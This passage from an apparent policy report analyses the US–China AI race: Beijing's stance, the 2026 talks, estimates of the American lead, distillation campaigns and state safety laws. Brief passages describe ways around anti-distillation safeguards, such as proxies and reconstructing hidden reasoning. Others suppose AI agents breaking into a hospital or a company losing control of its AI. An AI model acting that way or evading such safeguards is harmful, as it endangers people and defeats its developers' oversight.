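Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a more specific version in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), he cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which endangered China's critical infrastructure. He also worried that hostile people could use AI to threaten the country's "political,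 institutional, and ideological security". His essay appeared on the same day as Amodei's, which warned the United States about Chinese AI.

The government also treats AI companies and their staff as national assets. It blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent, and it has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Hsu writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some Chinese models. That would be a considerable change, because in July Xi was still telling the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He urged countries to use open-source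 AI, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing economies.

Xi's offer can be sincere and still be competitive, since a country whose models everyone uses has influence. According to JPMorganChase, the Americans are betting that the most capable models will bring an unmatchable strategic advantage, while the Chinese are betting that widespread use, especially in physical industries, will matter more. If so, Arcesati is right that China wants to win, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that it isn't racing to AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AGI is unlikely to be a finish line for anyone, because competitors would copy it, as the Soviet Union copied the bomb.

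On the whole, the evidence fits a government that wants to lead in AI and fears American power, but hasn't organised the country to build superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concluded in 2025 that a race to AGI wasn't yet under way. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI later. His argument depends on China being able to join the race quickly once it has a reason to, and American officials might be giving it a reason by repeatedly telling the Chinese that there is a race.

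### How American race talk sounds in China

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true because people act on it. They describe what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. America spends more on AI because it fears China. Chinese officials can't be sure the spending is defensive, so they spend more too, and Americans then point to the Chinese spending as proof that they were right to fear China. Both countries end up less secure, although neither wanted a race. Rendall and colleagues give the same warning.

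In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. When American officials announce that they are racing for global dominance, China's confidence falls, and it can fall too low for China to hold back, even if nothing has changed in American laboratories.

Chinese people who want stricter safety rules have said that this language makes their work harder. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at the conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one of the meetings brought up the plan's opening statement about a race and said it made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. A Chinese official who proposes a slow and expensive test has to explain why China should accept it while the United States promises to remove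 such obstacles. An American senator hears the same objection about China.

This is one remark at one conference, and it shows how an argument went rather than what the government decided. Beijing had wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, long before the Action Plan. Chinese officials also have an interest in blaming American rhetoric for a competition they would have entered anyway. But even a little damage could matter, because if a few Chinese officials who would have supported joint safety work now keep quiet, Americans lose some of the people in Beijing they most need.

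Academic contact has suffered too. In an article from Fudan University, researchers at an organisation called Nuwa warn that the split in the AI community is eroding the shared standards and evidence needed to govern AI safely. A professor who had spent much of his career abroad said he returned to China partly because Western countries were refusing visas to his Chinese doctoral students. When Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event in Congress with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

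When Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, Beijing responded with criticism. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU. de usar un “manual de Guerra”* (2026) reports that the editorial objected to three proposals: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, a crackdown on distillation, and better protection against the theft of model weights. The editorial also said that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

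The charge of hostility has some basis. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres abroad. Someone in Beijing could read the essay as a request that China fall further behind before negotiating. The analyst Lizzi Lee asked in The Korea Times what safety cooperation would look like if the United States wanted it while restricting China's access to compute.

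Other Chinese commentators doubted the companies' motives. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, told Global Times that people struggling to keep a lead "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would actually do so. Anthropic's later six-week delay is weak evidence against that prediction. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026) compares the proposal to the Feast at Hongmen, a banquet in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. The essay describes the trap as a joint slowdown that depends on testing models, monitoring compute and letting third parties verify the results. American companies already have standards for much of this, and on the essay's account these could become the international rules. China would then have to either accept rules that limit its chances of catching up, or refuse and look irresponsible.

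The essay also suggests that the companies have more ordinary motives: Anthropic wants to profit from writing the safety rules, OpenAI needs time to recover its enormous investments, and Musk wants his own AI company to catch up. American critics of Anthropic make similar claims about it. But a slowdown could serve all these interests and still reduce the danger.

Even restrictions that Americans adopt for safety can look hostile from China. According to Wang and Zhang (2026) in the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Washington demanded in June 2026 that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone. Wang and Zhang compared the demand to Cold War tactics.

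### The talks of 2026

The two governments have kept talking. In 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. That was a sensible place to begin, because neither government wants such groups to have a tool like Claude Mythos Preview. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that dealing with chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

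Xi visited Washington on 24 September, less than two weeks after the exchange about Amodei's essay. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. This is a serious gap, because if a Chinese company found that its agents had broken into an American hospital, nothing in the announcement would require officials in Beijing to admit it.

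Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was more guarded, writing in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). So the White House wants to exchange information without accepting common rules, while Xi has been calling for a global framework.

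In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be more useful than a hotline, because it could prevent accidents instead of reporting them. Trump then went to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which Xi chaired. In his speech on 19 November Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After the summit he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Trump could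 favour similar national rules while rejecting an international regulator, but he didn't say what the rules would be.

The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he described the agreement in two ways. The broader version covers "any military decisions". In the narrower one, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports, "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Under that wording, a general could order an invasion and let drones choose every target. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so no text shows which version Xi accepted. Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret it loosely. Liao says the Chinese army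 wants to act faster than its opponents, and in September the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two leaders did discuss AI there, and that may have been the exchange. If so, it produced a spoken understanding about weapons and an intention to work on rules, but no published method for testing models and no definition of an incident.

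Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. He said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". This isn't hypocrisy, since the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated while they competed. But Chinese officials hear the same people talk about cooperation and about winning in the same week.

### What would settle the question

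Speeches are cheap, and both readings of China can explain most of them. Some actions would be harder to explain away.

| What to look for | If Beijing were racing to superintelligence | If Beijing mainly wanted AI for the economy | China by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Officials direct them, with chips from several companies | Companies plan and pay for their own | No concerted move to centralise compute, according to Transformer |
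| The best models | Secret, or for the state's use only | On sale or free to download | Many are free to download; officials have reportedly discussed limits on foreign access |
| Leading researchers | They disappear into secret projects | They publish and travel | They still publish, but officials have advised against travel to the United States |
| Inspection of large data centres | Beijing refuses, or cheats | Beijing might accept if the rules bound both countries | Untested |

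The first row describes what would be the strongest evidence. If officials took chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek for one enormous training run, it would be hard to keep claiming that only America is racing. Secrecy alone would be weaker evidence, because a government that cared only about exports might also hide its best models from competitors. A very large training run at Alibaba, even with no officials involved, would also be evidence that China was racing in the way America is.

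Hawks and Chinese sceptics distrust verification for opposite reasons. NIPP (2026), a paper from a hawkish American research institute, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while the rule of law would oblige Americans to comply. The Huxiu essay warns that America would use the same agreement to keep China behind. If NIPP were right, we would expect Beijing to have encouraged Amodei's call for a slowdown, since an agreement that only Americans obeyed would help China, but Beijing attacked him. This is only weak evidence against NIPP, because his plan included chip controls, and Beijing might welcome an agreement without them.

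A fairer test would be to offer mutual inspections, with the same limits and access in both countries and inspectors whom neither government had chosen alone. If Beijing agreed and let them into its largest data centres, a secret race would become much less likely. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government may keep foreigners out for ordinary military and commercial reasons, as the Pentagon would. The Trump administration is unlikely to make such an offer soon, since Kratsios has rejected anything that resembles "a globalist scheme of control".

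## How large is the American lead, and what would slowing down cost?

Chinese companies might overtake American ones during a slowdown even if Beijing isn't organising a race to superintelligence. While advising the White House, David Sacks said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which quotes him, argues that Chinese companies keep up largely because of American help. If that is right, they would slow down when American companies did. The two sides disagree about how far behind China is and how much further behind it would be without that help.

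### Months, votes and points

The most widely quoted figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score for each model. Epoch measures how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. That gap has averaged about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach America's present level. Governments care more about that one, but it is a forecast, and the two are equal only if both countries keep moving at the same speed.

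Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because companies release models at irregular intervals. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American model from January, the gap is five months. If no better Chinese model appears by November, the gap grows to ten months, even though Chinese companies have not slowed down. Something like this happened to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

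Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller-sounding number, 2.7 per cent, which Global Times cited as the "overall performance gap" between the two countries. War on the Rocks traces it to a single leaderboard, Arena, where the gap had been 17 per cent in 2023. Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which is better and turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

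On the rating scale used in chess, a difference of 39 points means that voters should prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent. People comparing two short answers also can't tell which model would do better at a week of programming. On Artificial Analysis's index, which uses difficult tests instead of votes, the best public American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese score is 28 per cent lower, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

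The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Heffernan reports that a later joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the newest American models.

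Those two findings can both be true. AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. At that rate, a model five months behind the leader has half its cyber ability.

### Models held back from release

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk points out that Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models unreleased for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in August and releases it in September, the public gap is five months but the real gap is seven. ChinaTalk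 therefore adds two months to Epoch's figure, for a lead of about nine months.

The two-month figure is one analyst's guess. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has unreleased models too, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how much better their internal models are than their public ones. Those disclosures would replace the guess about American models, but not about Chinese ones.

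### Sixteen times the compute

The American advantage in chips is much larger than the advantage in models. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria puts American compute in October 2026 at more than 30 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), compared with about one million in China and almost another million that Chinese companies can use remotely. That is a ratio of about 15. The podcast's host suggested 10 as the worst case. IFP's own August report also gives a ratio of 10.

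The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A ratio between leading laboratories can differ from a ratio between countries, and counting new chips gives a different answer from counting those already installed. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China received less than 10 per cent. The American share was rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

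Based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP finds that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The lead is this short because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Figures from earlier sections give a similar result. If a laboratory's compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, and better algorithms triple what each chip achieves, as Aschenbrenner estimates, the combined gain is twelvefold a year. A 16-fold gain then takes a little over 13 months.

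However, Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP attributes the other six and a half months of the expected lead to distillation, and bases its estimate partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, or from four doublings to two, and so halve the lead.

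IFP's August report has somewhat different numbers. It combines the tenfold advantage with a lead of about eight months, and says that stopping distillation could add about seven more. The seven-month figure is attributed to "a US industry estimate", so it may come from companies that want the government to act against distillation. Saif Khan, one of the report's lead authors, also told the Hindustan Times, in *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan now works at a think tank that split off from IFP. These estimates agree, but they aren't independent.

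### What Chinese companies take from American models

Distillation has become more valuable because companies now train models differently. A model first learns to imitate text from the internet, then improves by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute because most attempts fail. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from 5 per cent in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A company that distils a finished model, by training its own model on the finished one's answers, gets much of the benefit without running the failed attempts. In one published study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

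In 2026, Anthropic reported two sets of campaigns by Chinese companies to collect output from its models. Toner (2026) described the first in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of them in three months, and ChinaTalk says it targeted software engineering and long tasks.

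The increase may partly reflect better detection. China denies that its companies extract abilities from American models, and Anthropic, which is asking Congress to outlaw the practice, itself chose which messages to count. A campaign can also help companies that took no part in it. CNAS (2026) notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model.

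Anthropic and OpenAI have since made copying harder. Both hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts at extraction. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses. It says early evidence suggests the new measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

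There are ways around this. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is the hardest skill to protect, because much of a coding agent's work happens on the customer's own computer, where every edit and test is visible. A Chinese company can run the code and train on the code that works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research, since building AI is mostly software work.

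ChinaTalk prefers the word *drafting*, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Distillation is one form. A follower can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for perhaps a tenth of the price, read about techniques that work, or steal secrets. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

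### Doubts about distillation

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start, but says it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" what Chinese laboratories have achieved, because copying improves a model only so much and the laboratories publish real innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the first three companies had used Claude for and found the likely effect very mixed. Much distillation is routine cleaning of existing data, which several companies' models could do.

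Chan's point doesn't contradict IFP's estimate, which credits distillation with closing half of a 13-month gap, not with all of China's progress. Beren's does contradict it if he means that cutting off distillation would barely widen the gap. His position requires another explanation for how Chinese companies stay within seven months of American ones with a sixteenth of the compute. Better algorithms are the obvious candidate. Anson Ho of Epoch doubts this explanation because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and because American companies can adopt Chinese improvements anyway. But nobody has measured the alternatives to distillation well enough to rule them out.

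Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. (Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.) The limits of copying are important for anyone considering a slowdown, because a follower can draw level by copying the leader but can't learn what the leader doesn't know.

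### What limits on compute would cost

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers two ways America might slow down. In the first, the government limits either the compute companies can put into development or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that America would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

IFP's figures show how that could be. (The arithmetic from here on is this report's own.) Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25:

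lead without distillation = 3.25 months × number of doublings in the compute advantage

Halving American compute removes one doubling and leaves a lead of 9.75 months. The lead that remains after distillation depends on how much distillation recovers, which might always be 6.5 months or always be half of the gap.

| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
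|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

So halving American compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months in the first case and about 1.6 in the second. The first case, a fixed number of months, fits the idea that distillation works like a fourfold supply of chips. It can't hold when the lead is very small, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. The second case, a fixed share, allows for that but may understate the loss. IFP says that a student model learns less from a teacher much larger than itself, so Chinese companies would find American models easier to copy if they were smaller.

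By the figures in IFP's August report, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 15 months before accounting for distillation, and each doubling adds about 4.5 months. Halving American compute would then shorten an eight-month lead by 2.4 to 4.5 months. America would still be at least three months ahead under all these assumptions.

A one-time cut is the mildest kind of limit, though. If American companies stopped adding compute and China's doubled every year, the American lead without distillation would shrink by another 3.25 months each year. The loss would be larger if Anthropic is right that finding better algorithms also takes compute.

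The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much automation speeds up progress. Suppose the limits halved the pace of American progress while China continued as before. By the usual estimate, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months, and then China would pull ahead. But if IFP is right, Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without copying, and copying can't put them ahead of the leader. They might catch up after 13 months, but they couldn't take the lead until their own work had closed the full 13-month gap, which would take 26 months. By then American researchers would have gained 13 extra months.

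This changes Amodei's limit on how much democracies can slow down, which was the size of their lead. If copying hides half of the gap, they can slow down by about twice as much before China pulls ahead, though China would be level with them at the frontier for some of that time. If Beren is right, there is no hidden half, and Amodei's limit stays the same.

The calculation is weakest for agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating research, because Chinese models appear to be closest to American ones there. If a Chinese company used those models to automate its own research while American companies held back, it might no longer need to copy others.

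### What holding models back would cost

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

ChinaTalk puts the public gap at seven months and the real gap at nine. If American companies held every model for six months longer, the effect on those gaps would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American releases. If it didn't rely on them at all, the public gap would shrink to one month and the real gap would stay at nine. If it relied on them entirely, Chinese models would also arrive six months later, so the public gap would stay at seven months and the real gap would grow to 15. Halfway between, the public gap would be four months and the real gap 12, so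 the real lead doesn't shrink in any of the three cases.

American companies could also lose customers by slowing down. People who want American AI to win the world market care about the public gap because a customer choosing between a free Chinese model and an American one that is a month ahead may well take the free one. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to China. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The lost revenue could still slow American development by leaving companies less money for chips.

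An unreleased model can also be stolen, and the Institute for Progress agrees that companies can't yet keep out a determined state. One theft would give China the model itself months before its release, instead of only the chance to imitate it afterwards. Delaying release also wouldn't slow development in the way that pacing is meant to, because companies could go on using their unreleased models to build better ones. The dangers of automated research would remain, and the public would know less about what the companies had.

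### How much of a lead is enough?

If slowing down would shorten America's lead by a few months, whether that is acceptable depends on how large a lead America needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better, which would mean the time to slow down never comes.

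Qian thinks much of the fear concerns advantages that would help China very little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but it is short of advanced chips to power with it. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's supposed wealth of data does not help much either, because companies in both countries start by training on mostly the same internet data, and later training needs specialised data that Chinese companies have only begun to produce.

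This argument is persuasive for a slowdown of about a year, but during a longer one China could make more chips and train more people. The value of each month also depends on what the lead is for. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology. But someone who expects automated research to turn a lead of months into one of years would want to keep every month.

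### What would settle it

The crackdown on distillation is already a rough test of how much distillation narrows the gap. If the countermeasures hold, the gap should widen from about seven months towards 13 if IFP's estimate is right, but hardly change if Beren is right. The result will take a while to appear, because Chinese companies can keep training on the answers they have already collected.

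In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months. But the United States had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore come from fewer chips, less copying or both.

Comparing skills could distinguish between the two explanations. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skill from copying much better than its coding skill. If copying matters a great deal, Chinese models should now fall behind faster in mathematics than in coding, whereas a shortage of chips should hurt both. If ByteDance keeps to its founder's ban on distillation and still holds its place against Chinese rivals that continue distilling, after allowing for its larger supply of chips, that would be good evidence for Beren's view.

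The release of Claude Mythos Preview to only selected partners in April is a partial test of delayed release, because Chinese companies had little chance to copy the model. IFP still expected Chinese organisations to have an equally capable model widely available by the end of the year, after the usual lag of about eight months. If they do, holding Mythos back did little to slow them. If they take a year or more, ChinaTalk's case is stronger, although Chinese companies have since had other powerful American models to learn from.

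## Do safety rules at home cost the United States the lead?

Halving American companies' computing power would shrink the United States' lead over China. Most of the rules American lawmakers have debated are much milder. They would make the largest developers publish safety plans, test their models for dangerous abilities and report accidents. Opponents have said in nearly every fight over AI law since 2024 that even these rules would help China win.

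### Vetoes, orders and a moratorium

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on safety testing, despite the warnings about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, so the warnings may not have been decisive in his veto.

Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump, who revoked it in January 2025, called such requirements "onerous". When the White House then asked companies what its AI Action Plan should contain, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, according to Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks this line of argument, quotes OpenAI's claim that state rules could undermine national security and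 Google's request that federal law override them. Anthropic, which now backs candidates who favour regulation, asked the government to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment".

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to copy European rules. The American Edge Project, a campaign group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Failing the Future*, Leicht, a critic who wants the accelerationists to do better, calls the moratorium "empty" preemption because Congress would have overridden the states without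 passing any rules of its own.

### Preemption without Congress

Trump then tried to restrain the states on his own. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can override a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

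The administration has had more success with pressure than with legal arguments. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). After Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled. Other states went ahead with their own rules.

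| State | Main provisions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Large developers publish safety policies, report serious incidents and don't punish whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado (AI Act of 2024) | Institutions that use AI for important decisions check it every year for discrimination | The governor signed a weaker law, based on notice, in May 2026 |
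| Connecticut (SB 5) | A broad AI law | The governor signed it in 2026, though the industry asked for a veto |
| Utah (HB 286) | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days | Died in the state Senate; Fiefia plans to bring it back |

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what kind, and argued that winning would help with the risks. Winning would help with the risk of China using a powerful AI against America, but not with the risk of an American company losing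 control of its own AI.

Trump also called the warnings "a hoax". He asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, made nearly the opposite complaint. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that keep newer rivals out. A rule that bankrupted Anthropic wouldn't protect it from competition, so their complaints can't both be true of the same rule.

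Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, so it already had a selfish reason to be careful. The threat of lawsuits is a serious alternative to regulation because it doesn't delay companies that take proper care. But a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so it has too little reason to worry about the largest disasters. A company that slows down alone also mostly lets its rivals pass it.

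On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

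The accord weakens the argument that safety measures would make the United States lose the race. A voluntary audit takes as long as a mandatory one. If the administration thinks American companies can undergo outside audits without losing their lead, it must object to the legal requirement, or to what legislators might demand next.

The government has delayed models even without a federal safety law. In June, it took two Anthropic models offline for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. As The Straits Times points out, it had to use export-control law to do so. Under a law written for the purpose, Anthropic could have known in advance what its safeguards had to withstand.

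### Leading the Future and the midterms

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it in August 2025 to oppose, among other things, policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Public First, which received money from Anthropic and Amodei, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules.

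The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which cites an analysis by The Intercept. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Bores lost in June. But Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

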